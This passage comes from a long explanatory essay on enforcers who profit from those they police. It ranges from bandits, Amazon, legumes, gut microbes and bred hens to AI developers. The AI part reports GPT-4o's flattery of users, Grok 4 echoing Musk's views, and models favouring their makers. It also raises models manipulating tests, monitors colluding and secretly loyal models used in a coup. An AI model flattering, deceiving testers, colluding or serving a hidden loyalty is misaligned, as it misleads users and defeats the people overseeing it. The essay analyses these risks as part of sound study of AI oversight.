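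Sánchez de la Sierra also found that having a stationary bandit from a militia or the Congolese army made villagers better off. This comparison is less reliable than the one between minerals, because armed groups chose where to settle and may have preferred villages that were already doing well. He also had to rely largely on villagers' memories of earlier years.

In a later study of bandits who lose the ability to tax, *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (2021), Henn, Sánchez de la Sierra and colleagues examined a military operation that stopped Congolese rebels from collecting taxes. The rebels then began to plunder the people they had been taxing. Negotiating with rebels did not lead them to plunder, but it encouraged new rebel groups to form. Driving an abusive enforcer from power can therefore leave the people he policed worse off, at least for a while, if he stays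 nearby and no longer has a stake in what they produce.

### Rulers who gain from poor growth

National dictators fit the theory less well. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that the theory treats rulers such as Stalin and Mao as profit-maximisers. Olson did recognise that rulers spend much of what they take on armies, prestige and conquest. A ruler who values these more than income may accept or even cause poverty among his subjects to get them.

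Debs (2010) notes in *Economic theories of dictatorship* that many modern dictators have lasted for decades while their economies did badly. Olson assumes that a ruler's policies don't affect how long he stays in power, but a dictator may survive partly because growth is poor. The people most likely to replace him are members of his own government. If he lets a capable minister run the economy well, the minister gains a reputation and perhaps a following. The ruler can prevent this by moving officials around before they achieve anything, as Mobutu did in Zaire. An official who expects to leave soon has little reason to care whether his province prospers, which puts him in the same position as Olson's roving bandits.

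In a model by Timothy Besley and Masayuki Kudamatsu, dictatorships do better when the clique around the leader can replace him without losing its own power. Their data on governments since 1800 supported this, as growth tended to accompany turnover of leaders. Olson wanted a ruler to feel secure so that he would look far ahead, while Besley and Kudamatsu wanted him to fear dismissal for bad results. Both can be right, because a ruler who expects to stay for as long as he governs well has reason to plan ahead and to fear dismissal.

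### Why a strong ruler cannot simply promise

A ruler who intends to respect property also needs his subjects to believe it. The political scientist Barry Weingast observed in 1995 that a government strong enough to protect property and enforce contracts is also strong enough to confiscate its citizens' wealth. This power can harm the ruler himself if it makes people unwilling to trust him. Suppose a king could turn a loan of 100 into 130 and repay 110. Both he and his lenders would gain, but if no court can make him repay, they may refuse to lend, and he loses the 20 he would have made. He needs to make a credible commitment, which is a promise that will still be in his interest to keep when it falls due.

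Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that England solved this problem after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which James II lost the throne to William and Mary. Earlier Stuart kings had forced wealthy subjects to lend them money and dismissed judges who ruled against them. In 1672, Charles II suspended payments on much of his debt. After the revolution, the Crown needed Parliament's consent for taxes, and Parliament began to meet every year. From 1701, the law protected judges from dismissal at the king's pleasure. A king who broke the settlement could expect to lose his throne, since his opponents had removed two kings within forty years.

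Parliament could have confiscated property in the king's place. North and Weingast thought that several things restrained it, including independent courts and the varied interests of its members, many of whom had their own property to protect. Olson stresses that none of the groups that defeated James was strong enough to rule alone, so each preferred to share Parliament with its rivals and have courts and a Bill of Rights as protection against them. On his account, the institutions lasted because no group could gain by overthrowing them, much as the guards in an honest circle obey because they expect the others to.

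North and Weingast's main evidence was the growth of public borrowing. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to about £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s. Lenders apparently trusted the state much more than they had under the Stuarts.

Other economic historians doubt that the revolution changed so much. Gregory Clark found in 1996 no break around 1688 in returns on land and private lending, which suggests that most private property was already secure. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh argued in 2006 that British borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades after the revolution and rose and fell with wars. Taxes also increased steeply in those years, so lenders may have trusted the revenue as much as the constitution. These criticisms weaken the claim that constitutional limits brought quick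 economic benefits, but not North and Weingast's narrower point that a ruler can gain by giving up some power to break his word.

### Marketplaces that compete with their sellers

Amazon makes a similar promise to the independent businesses that sell on its website. It removes counterfeit goods and suspends sellers who buy fake reviews. It also decides which products appear first in search results and which seller gets the sale when a customer clicks the main purchase button. Amazon sells its own goods on the same pages, so it can benefit from how it treats competing sellers.

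Amazon's stake in the marketplace sometimes restrains it from favouring its own products. Suppose that a seller's $20 kettle earns Amazon $3 in commission. Amazon gains $2 by steering a customer to its own kettle if it would make $5 on that sale, but loses $1 if it would make only $2. Mistreated sellers may eventually leave, but that threat is weak when most of their customers shop on Amazon.

For *Competing with Complementors* (2018), Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu tracked products that only independent sellers offered on Amazon. Over ten months, Amazon began to sell about 3% of them itself, tending to choose products that were already successful. This hurt the affected sellers, who became less inclined to expand on the site, but it helped buyers in the short term by making shipping cheaper, and demand for the products rose. The study did not measure how many new products sellers might not develop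 because they expect Amazon to copy successful ones.

Evidence on search results is more direct. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay found in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (2023) that Amazon's own brands ranked higher than products with similar prices, ratings and other observable traits. Customers may value something about those brands that the researchers couldn't observe, so the gap doesn't prove that Amazon deliberately favours its own brands.

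European regulators first dealt with Amazon case by case. In 2020, the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon was using sellers' confidential data, such as orders and revenues, to guide its own retail business. Amazon disagreed, but in 2022 it promised to stop using the data this way and to treat all sellers equally when choosing the main offer on a page. The Commission accepted the promises, which were to last several years, and imposed no fine.

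The European Union's Digital Markets Act turned similar duties into general rules, which have bound Amazon since March 2024. The act bans large platforms from ranking their own products above similar ones from other sellers (self-preferencing) and from using sellers' non-public data to compete with them. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for repeated offences. In the United States, which has no equivalent law, the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in 2023, alleging among other things that it biased search results towards its own products. The court set the trial for February 2027.

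The European rule lets Amazon remain both enforcer and competitor, so an outsider has to detect any bias. In March 2024, the Commission began gathering information on whether Amazon was favouring its own brands. To prove a breach, it must show how the products would have ranked under neutral treatment, but Amazon designs the ranking system and holds most of the data needed to check it. Forcing Amazon to give up the marketplace or its own retail business would remove the conflict of interest, but customers could lose the cheaper shipping that Zhu and Liu observed when Amazon competed with its sellers.

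## Enforcers from outside the population: hosts and breeders

Unlike Amazon, which sells alongside the businesses it polices, a soybean plant has no descendants among the root bacteria it polices and only uses what they produce. These bacteria, called rhizobia, enter from the soil and live in small swellings called nodules. There they fix nitrogen, turning nitrogen gas from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them carbon in return. *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential* explains that rhizobia multiply to high densities in a nodule and return to the soil when the nodule dies. A strain that fixed less nitrogen could put more of the plant's carbon into its own growth while other strains kept the plant alive.

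*Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism* (Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues, 2003) tested how soybeans treat such a strain by turning cooperative bacteria into cheats. The researchers replaced the air around the nodules with argon and oxygen. Without nitrogen gas, the bacteria could fix only about 1% of the usual amount, according to UC Davis' *Cooperation is a No-brainer for Symbiotic Bacteria*. The researchers did this to whole plants, to half of a plant's roots and to single nodules. In the last two tests, the plant still got nitrogen from its other nodules, so a general shortage can't explain the results.

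The bacteria that fixed no nitrogen reproduced about half as much as the others. Kiers and colleagues found signs that the plant had reduced the oxygen supply to those bacteria's nodules. Halving a cheat's reproduction would outweigh a large gain from cheating. A cheat that could otherwise leave 30% more descendants than a cooperator would leave 35% fewer. In a later experiment, Kiers, Rousseau and Denison (*Measured sanctions*, 2006) found that plants also detect smaller differences in cooperation and punish accordingly.

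Other experiments have found no such penalty. When researchers infected soybeans with a mutant strain that could not fix nitrogen, they recovered as many living bacteria from the nodules it formed as from those formed by the normal strain. *Stabilizing mechanisms in a legume-rhizobium mutualism* (2009) found no sign that plants gave poor partners smaller nodules, and suggests that plants recognise good partners before nodules form. Some legumes may therefore rely more on choosing their bacteria than on punishing them.

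A plant that punishes has no second-order free-rider problem, because it can use the carbon it withholds from a useless nodule to feed a productive one, and it keeps all the extra nitrogen. West, Kiers and colleagues used a model in *Sanctions and mutualism stability* to show that such sanctions benefit the individual plant that imposes them.

### Keeping gut microbes on a leash

Animals have a harder job, because a gut contains hundreds or thousands of competing strains. Making a nutrient for the host usually slows a microbe's growth a little. In a simulation in *The evolution of the host microbiome as an ecosystem on a leash* (Foster, Schluter and colleagues, 2017), a strain that grew 1% faster than its rival displaced it within days. The host, however, is a single organism that benefits from the whole community. Foster and colleagues therefore expect that much of gut microbes' helpfulness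 comes from the host controlling them through its immune system, its mucus and the food it supplies.

*Host control and the evolution of cooperation in host microbiomes* (Sharp and Foster, 2022) models when hosts would evolve to control their microbes. In the model, hosts and microbes can both invest in helping each other, and hosts can also invest in favouring the more helpful microbes. Control uses the host's energy and reduces the number of microbes, including useful ones.

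In hosts that live about as long as their microbes, control evolves only when relatedness among the microbes is fairly low, much as policing does in Frank's model. But a human generation lasts about 30 years, while gut bacteria can reproduce within hours. Cheats therefore have thousands of generations in which to displace cooperators inside a single person, unless the host uses control to favour cooperators during that time. This is why control benefits a long-lived host at any level of relatedness.

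Hosts stop benefiting from control when there are no cheats left to catch. In the model, hosts that received no new microbes from outside ended up with only cooperative ones. Control was then useless, so the hosts lost it, and cooperation collapsed. Real hosts keep meeting new strains, some of them dangerous, so control remains useful. Control also brings little benefit when microbes hardly affect the host. Pitcher plants, which digest insects in pools of water, seem to do little to regulate the microbes in those pools.

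Sharp and Foster then looked for the effects of host control in bacterial genomes. Many bacteria swim with flagella, whip-like tails that help them stay in the gut but also break through its lining. Across 3,833 strains, bacteria that live in hosts had lost their flagella at a higher rate than those that live elsewhere, and a second set of 13,757 genomes gave the same result. Bacteria in vertebrates were also less likely than others to lose the ability to make butyrate, a waste product that feeds the cells of the colon. Hosts differ from soil and water in many ways, so host control may not explain the whole pattern. But flagella help bacteria persist in the gut, so it is not obvious why life there would favour losing them if the immune system did not respond to them.

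A host can select only for what it can detect. Once the microbes in Sharp and Foster's model could keep the trait that hosts monitored while cooperating less, they did, and both control and cooperation collapsed. Control therefore lasts only if it targets something that microbes can't easily change. The vertebrate receptor TLR5 does this by binding to a part of the flagellum that bacteria need for swimming. Among 1,535 strains from 11 gut species, only one had an unusual change at the four sites most important for detection. The stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* has escaped detection, but it needed several further mutations to keep swimming. Between 5% and 10% of people carry a mutation that disables TLR5. This mutation is associated with more infections but less autoimmune disease, so this form of control may also harm the host.

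Host control can leave microbes worse off even when they cooperate. *Host control of the microbiome* (Wilde, Slack and Foster, 2024) gives the example of oxygen. With plenty of oxygen, gut microbes could burn their food completely and keep the energy. Mammals keep oxygen scarce in the large intestine, which forces the microbes to leave butyrate and similar products for the host to absorb. Cattle take these products too, and then digest the microbes themselves for protein.

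### Selecting hens by the cage

Hens in a shared cage compete for food and space, and some peck their cage-mates to death. In 1982, the geneticist William Muir began an experiment to breed hens that would do this less. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, describes a method with four steps:

1. House hens that have the same father together in one cage, with their beaks untrimmed.
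2. Measure how well the hens in the cage survive and lay as a group.
3. Keep or reject the whole family on that result, however well any single hen has done.
4. Breed the next generation from the families kept, and start again.

*The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* adds that each cage held nine birds. The table gives Muir's annual results for the selected hens.

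| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen placed in the cage | 91 | 237 |

Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. If the hens had kept laying at the original rate, their longer lives would have raised the total to about 180 eggs per hen. Faster laying accounts for the rest of the increase. By the sixth generation, the selected hens' death rate was no higher than the 9.1% among unselected hens that lived alone, which had no cage-mates to peck them.

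Breeders usually select the best individual layers, which can make hens more aggressive. Suppose that each hen in a peaceful cage of nine lays 240 eggs a year. A bully gains 20 eggs by driving the others from the food, and each of her eight cage-mates loses 10. She lays 260 eggs and they lay 230 each, so a breeder who wants the best layer picks the bully. But in a cage of nine bullies, each hen gains 20 eggs and loses 80 to the other eight, which leaves her with 180. A breeder using Muir's method would reject that cage because it produces 1,620 eggs in total, while a peaceful cage produces 2,160.

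A later comparison found the same reversal in real hens. Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, describe a test of three lines from the same commercial stock. Muir had bred one line by selecting whole cages of hens and left another unselected. A company had selected the third for 20 more years, mainly by how well hens laid in single cages. The company's line laid the most eggs when hens lived alone, but Muir's line laid the most in cages of 12. By 58 weeks of age, 20% of Muir's hens had died in the shared cages, compared with 54% of the unselected hens and 89% of the company's. Farms normally see lower death rates because farmers trim hens' beaks and dim the lights to limit pecking.

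Housing relatives together is an important part of the method. In *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) selected quail for weight in two kinds of cage, one housing relatives and the other housing birds grouped at random. Weight increased ten times as fast in the cages of relatives, and fewer birds died (6.6% against 8.5%). A quail among relatives grows well partly because they leave it alone, so choosing heavy birds also favours the genes that make their relatives peaceful.

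Farms may find the gain harder to keep because most commercial hens are crosses between lines. When breeders crossed Muir's hens with an ordinary commercial line, the offspring were about as aggressive as the commercial birds, so both parent lines would probably need the same selection.

### Fast growth and lame chickens

Muir's hens became safer because deaths reduced egg production. Muir and colleagues argue that breeding programmes which take account of birds' effects on one another ensure that welfare improves along with production, but this follows only for harms that reduce production. Their discussion of dust-bathing, which hens use to control parasites, shows the problem. A breeder could save money by producing hens that no longer try to dust-bathe, but those hens would still have parasites and one less way to get rid of them.

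Broilers, which are chickens bred for meat, suffer this kind of harm on a large scale. Over 50 years, breeders increased the birds' growth rate by more than 300%. For *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (2008), Knowles, Kestin and colleagues sent veterinarians to 176 flocks belonging to five companies that together produced over half of Britain's broilers. The veterinarians scored how well 51,000 birds walked, typically a few days before slaughter at about 40 days old. Of these birds, 27.6% walked poorly and 3.3% could hardly walk, even though farms had already killed many of the lamest. Studies with painkillers suggest birds that walk this badly can be in pain.

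Most of the risks were linked to growth. Birds walked better if they had more hours of darkness, during which they eat less, or if their diet contained whole wheat, which they digest slowly. Knowles and colleagues concluded that farmers could reduce lameness but would probably produce less meat.

A farmer may lose little by leaving the birds lame. Suppose that faster growth makes every bird 10% heavier but also makes an extra fifth of the flock lame, and that lame birds weigh 5% less than they otherwise would. Lameness then reduces the flock's weight by 1%, but the flock still weighs almost 9% more than it would have without the faster growth. Selecting whole flocks by weight would not solve this, because the fast-growing flock would be heavier and so would be selected.

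Lameness in broilers is better established than the link between growth and bad legs. *Providing organic macro minerals and an elevated platform improved tibia characteristics* reports that slower-growing broilers walked better than fast-growing ones but had more of one bone abnormality and less of another. In Denmark, *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death* found leg disorders in more than 10% of the broilers that died or had to be put down, with no significant difference between types of production. However, that study examined dead birds, and many lame broilers survive until slaughter.

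Unlike a queen and her workers, breeders and their birds are not related. But breeders gain when the group does well, whereas the outside guarantor gained when his team failed. Breeders therefore have good reason to stop hens from killing one another, but little reason to slow the growth of a chicken that will be lame by the time it reaches slaughter weight. An enforcer outside the population suppresses the competition that reduces the output it wants. It tends to leave other harms alone, and it makes them worse if they come with higher output. Even the gentler hens could be harmed this way. Muir and colleagues note that farmers might be able to keep such hens at higher densities, and warn against using the birds' tolerance to justify extreme conditions.

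### Evasion and escape

Bacteria can resist an outside enforcer in ways that hens can't. They evolve quickly, and some have evolved to exploit the host's defences. Certain strains of *Salmonella*, for example, thrive in the inflammation they provoke in the gut. Many bacteria can also live elsewhere. Rhizobia return to the soil and may infect another plant, and gut microbes can spread to new hosts. Foster and colleagues would expect microbes to evolve ways of leaving a host if they did better outside it.

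Hens reproduce only when a breeder chooses them, so a strain that resisted selection would have no descendants. But the traits breeders measure can still mislead them. Muir and colleagues cite a comparison in which a docile strain of chickens took longer than a flighty one to return to a normal heart rate after a disturbance. The docile birds may have been too frightened to move. A breeder who selected for calm behaviour could therefore produce hens that suffer without showing it, much as a host can end up with microbes that keep the trait it monitors but stop cooperating.

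Caged hens also cannot leave, so any limit on their treatment has to come from other people. In a conventional American cage, each hen has 412–438 square centimetres, about two-thirds of a sheet of A4 paper. The European Union banned such cages from 2012 and now allows only cage-free systems and larger cages with perches, nests and places to dust-bathe. But hens in large, uncaged flocks are more likely to peck and kill one another, so they may need gentle flock-mates more than caged hens do. Early observations of Muir's hens on a commercial farm suggested that they stayed gentle in large floor pens.

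## AI developers: what they enforce and what they gain

Unlike a breeder, who can only choose among the hens that hatch, AI developers can also write down how they want a model to behave and train it until it usually does.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec, and its rival Anthropic publishes a constitution for its model, Claude. A developer can also put instructions in a system prompt, a text that the model receives before a conversation begins, and can change those instructions without retraining the model.

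Developers train models to follow their rules. In an explanation quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI says it starts with a base model, which has learned to predict text, and trains it on examples of ideal responses. The model then answers many prompts, and the company scores the answers using a set of reward signals. Training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. Whoever chooses the signals and their weights therefore has great influence over what the model learns to do.

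The developer also decides which models stay in use. It can run millions of copies of a model, replace it with an altered version or withdraw it. Companies that publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, give up much of this power because anyone can keep a copy and modify it.

Developers increasingly run models as agents, which carry out long tasks and often work in groups. The developer or customer who runs a group decides what each agent can see, which other agents it can contact and which actions need approval. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes plans to log all critical activity in the company's own AI development and to use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by staff and models.

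Developers use these powers to suppress deception, sabotage and the pursuit of goals nobody assigned. Anthropic is particularly concerned about models that AI companies use heavily in their own work, because these models could interfere with the training of their successors or with evidence about the successors' safety. Collusion matters most when one model monitors another, because a monitor that hides the other model's misconduct is as useless as Tirole's bribed supervisor.

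Developers, like hosts, can select only for what they can detect. Anthropic acknowledges that models may become better at recognising and manipulating tests. If they do, penalising the deception that testers notice could leave in place the deception they miss.

The comparison with hosts and breeders is a loose one, inferred from what developers can do. Wasps and hens compete with one another for offspring or food, whereas much of what a developer suppresses is its models' conduct towards customers and the developer itself. Critics of the industry more often draw on politics. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether AI companies should be allowed to police themselves, which is close to Juvenal's question.

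### What a developer stands to gain and lose

Anthropic published detailed accounts in 2026 because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September, twelve times as much as a year earlier. In the second quarter, OpenAI had less revenue than Anthropic and lost much more, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter*.

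| Company and quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, second quarter | $11.6 billion | $974 million profit |
| Anthropic, third quarter | $17 billion | $567 million loss |
| OpenAI, second quarter | $6.7 billion | $12.3 billion loss |

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by the amount of data its models process, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). The company therefore earns more when its models do more work, much as Olson's stationary bandit earns more from a bigger harvest.

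Anthropic also has to keep growing. Nolan reports that it has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026) describes a price war with Chinese competitors. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the share prospectus, concludes that the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build better AI. By his account, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

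These pressures favour speed, but they also give a developer good reason to keep its models honest. A customer whose coding agent lies about its test results can switch to a rival. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic relies on a small number of large customers, including Microsoft, and wins business partly on its reputation for safety. The document it describes has 335 pages, 93 of them about risks to the investment. Anthropic warns there that unsafe models could bring regulation and damage its reputation, and that a serious incident at any leading developer could hurt the whole industry.

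Developers are largely exempt from the rules they train into their models. A company can teach its public model to refuse dangerous requests and give its own staff a version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic recommends that developers stop even their chief executives from getting around internal rules on AI use once AI can greatly speed up research. But this is one of its industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic says it can't promise to follow alone.

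Models have no vote on who runs the company that develops them. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to stay in control indefinitely through a special class of share. Together with the employees, they can overrule the trust meant to hold the company to its public mission. Outsiders, such as evaluators, courts and lawmakers, are therefore largely responsible for detecting and correcting a developer's abuses.

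### A reward for pleasing users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

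The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had helped prevent flattery.

Suppose, for example, that the original signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If ratings make up 20% of the total score, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 5.8. If they make up half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7 to 6.5. Training can therefore start to reward breaking the developer's written rules even if those rules stay the same.

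*The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that some testers found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI released the update because users in trials liked it. Nobody had told the testers to look for flattery. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, after complaints.

OpenAI blamed the flattery on giving too much weight to short-term feedback, and nothing in its account suggests that the flattery was intended. But people tend to return to a product they like, so the mistake could have been profitable. Commercial interest also helps explain the quick reversal, since the flattery was embarrassing enough for users to complain in public. OpenAI might have kept a milder version if users had enjoyed it without noticing the flattery.

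### A model that looked up its owner's opinions

In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released its Grok 4 model. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and Palestine, 54 of the 64 citations in its answer concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). Reporters found the same behaviour on other subjects. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* reports that when a journalist asked whether humans should colonise Mars, Grok began by looking for Musk's latest posts about it.

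The system prompt did not tell Grok to match Musk's views. *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (The Decoder, 2025) reports xAI's explanation that when users asked what the model thought, it inferred that it should match the views of xAI or Musk. It also reports that xAI changed the system prompt to tell Grok not to base its answers on their stated beliefs. The company said it was working on a fix to the model itself and did not want Grok to copy its developers' opinions.

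If xAI's account is right, a model can reflect its owner's views without anyone ordering it to. Grok's behaviour was easy to catch because users could read its searches. A model that had absorbed Musk's opinions in training could give them without searching, so its answers would look like independent judgments.

### Favouring the maker and restricting rivals

A developer could also gain if its models recommended its own products. In *DarkBench* (2025), Esben Kran and colleagues tested models from five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, for six kinds of manipulative behaviour, including favouring the developer's products. They concluded that some models were designed to do this. The models' answers alone are weak evidence of design, though, because a model may have learned to praise its maker from its training text.

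Such bias is fairly easy to find in a chatbot, because testers can ask several companies' models to compare the same products. Agents that choose and buy software for a customer would be harder to check because, as with Amazon's search rankings, an investigator would need to know what a neutral agent would have chosen.

Developers restrict their rivals openly through contracts. In 2025, OpenAI's terms of use barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's commercial terms barred them from using its services to train such models. Developers have a reasonable case for this, because training on a model's answers is a cheap way to copy abilities that were expensive to create, and the copy may lack the original's safeguards. But the ban also covers careful competitors, who might have offered customers a safer alternative. It is also awkward for developers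 to impose, since they trained their own models on vast amounts of other people's writing, often without asking.

### Models with a secret loyalty

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a much more serious abuse in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes a state today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they may refuse. Advanced AI could do their work instead. The leader of an AI project could train models to be secretly loyal to him. These models could pass safety tests, come into use in the military and government, and later act on his behalf. If they helped train their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.

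In Myerson's account, courtiers restrain the ruler. A ruler served by loyal machines would have little to fear from courtiers, and so would be free of one of the main restraints that have kept human enforcers in check.

An AI model trained to be secretly loyal to a plotter is a possibility, not a known case. The plotter would need enough access to alter the training, and colleagues who failed to notice or agreed to help. The loyalty would also have to survive testing and later rounds of training. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing models for secret loyalties and giving several parties access to the most capable systems, so that no small group has them to itself.

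An AI developer has a strong commercial reason to stop an employee from secretly training its models to be loyal to him, because no government would knowingly buy such a model. That reason is less reliable when the plotter runs the company, because he might gain far more from the models' loyalty than he would lose on his shares.

### The promise to pause

As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic once promised to pause development if a model was about to reach the next level of capability before the safeguards for that level were ready. The first version of its policy, published in 2023, set out the levels and the safeguards each would require.

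It dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for action by other companies and governments.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that protection against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible.

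Competition led to all of this. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research and influence events.

The problem resembles the one in Frank's groups, with developers as the members and nobody to police them. Suppose two developers each expect to earn 50 and can either wait for better safeguards or release a model early. Releasing early takes 20 in sales from a rival who waits. But every early release also costs each developer 8 in expected damage to the industry's reputation, and costs the public 30.

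| | First developer earns | Second developer earns | Expected harm to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Only the first releases early | 62 | 22 | 30 |
| Both release early | 34 | 34 | 60 |

Each developer earns more by releasing early, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both waited. A unilateral promise to wait is expensive to keep, which supports Anthropic's complaint.

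In the example, one developer's restraint halves the harm to the public, so the example does not show that one developer waiting while others continue makes the world less safe. Anthropic's conclusion also requires assuming that the good a careful company does from its place at the front outweighs the risk it adds by staying there. That may be true, but the company making the judgment also profits from it.

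Anthropic kept some commitments to delay. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay for as long as it believes its lead is significant. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has made a strong case that the model is safe, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Both conditions are hard to meet in a close race between secretive companies. Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer normally make the final decision. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors already pose, the board and the trust must also approve it.

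The company also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a list of safety goals it would grade itself against. These publications make its conduct easier to judge but do not require it to stop.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its word, and asks why any other developer should now make such a promise. Anthropic could have kept the promise in name by defining the higher safety levels so that they would be easy to reach. It says it considered this and decided it would defeat the levels' purpose. It also maintains that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals went ahead, had not yet arisen.

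Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It put the filters into use in May 2025, at what it calls a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first version. Anthropic met the requirements it could afford and withdrew the promise before the expensive ones took effect. North and Weingast would not have called the promise a credible commitment, because the later safeguards would have been costly and Anthropic could rewrite the promise with its own board's approval.

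### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. They concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

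Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker and the economist Oliver Hart, who shared a Nobel prize with Holmström for work on contracts. Some signatories want AI development to stop and others want it to go faster, but Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said they all saw a threat in any company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Anthropic's case against pausing alone depends on that assumption.

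The signatories wrote that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but objected that Anthropic alone uses a reputation for safety to attract money and staff. They did not argue that its models are more dangerous than other companies'. Some signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, helped found xAI and now runs another AI company. This doesn't make the charges wrong, and Madison would have expected rivals to be among the first to make them.

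Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts part of the criticism. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and he called for slower progress. He answers the charge of hypocrisy with the idea of a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also maintains that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He admits that leading speeds up the whole field, but thinks a leader can also pull others further towards safety.

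The spread of safety policies in 2023 fits his account. The weakness of a race to the top is that it rewards practices that recruits and customers can see and rivals can afford to copy. Recruits and customers would see a long pause, but few companies could afford to copy it.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. Delaying a product in a price war is a real sacrifice, and it counts against the view that the company acts only for profit. But a developer can pause general release while still training stronger models and using them internally, and Anthropic can end its pause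 when it likes.

### Harms that cost the developer little

Developers have the most reason to suppress conduct that quickly hurts a paying customer who can tell which model was responsible. Other harms can be serious without hurting the developer much.

Some of AI's harms fall on people who never chose to use it. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that the prospectus covers harm to the public only as a possible cost to Anthropic. With Oxfam, he has compiled a register of 103 AI risks that records who was harmed. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged and a Kenyan worker who labelled disturbing material. These cases involve other organisations' systems, so they are not evidence against Anthropic's models, but they show the kinds of harm that a list of risks to shareholders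 can leave out.

Other harms develop slowly in satisfied customers. Chakravorti describes a Polish doctor who became less skilled after relying too much on an algorithm. He notes that the prospectus mentions overreliance once and never mentions loss of skill. Suppose an AI system saves a doctor an hour a day, but after three years she can no longer do the work as well without it. She has little reason to complain, and her dependence makes her less likely to cancel. A developer that charges for use would earn more from her, much as a farmer can earn more from a flock that grows faster but has bad legs.

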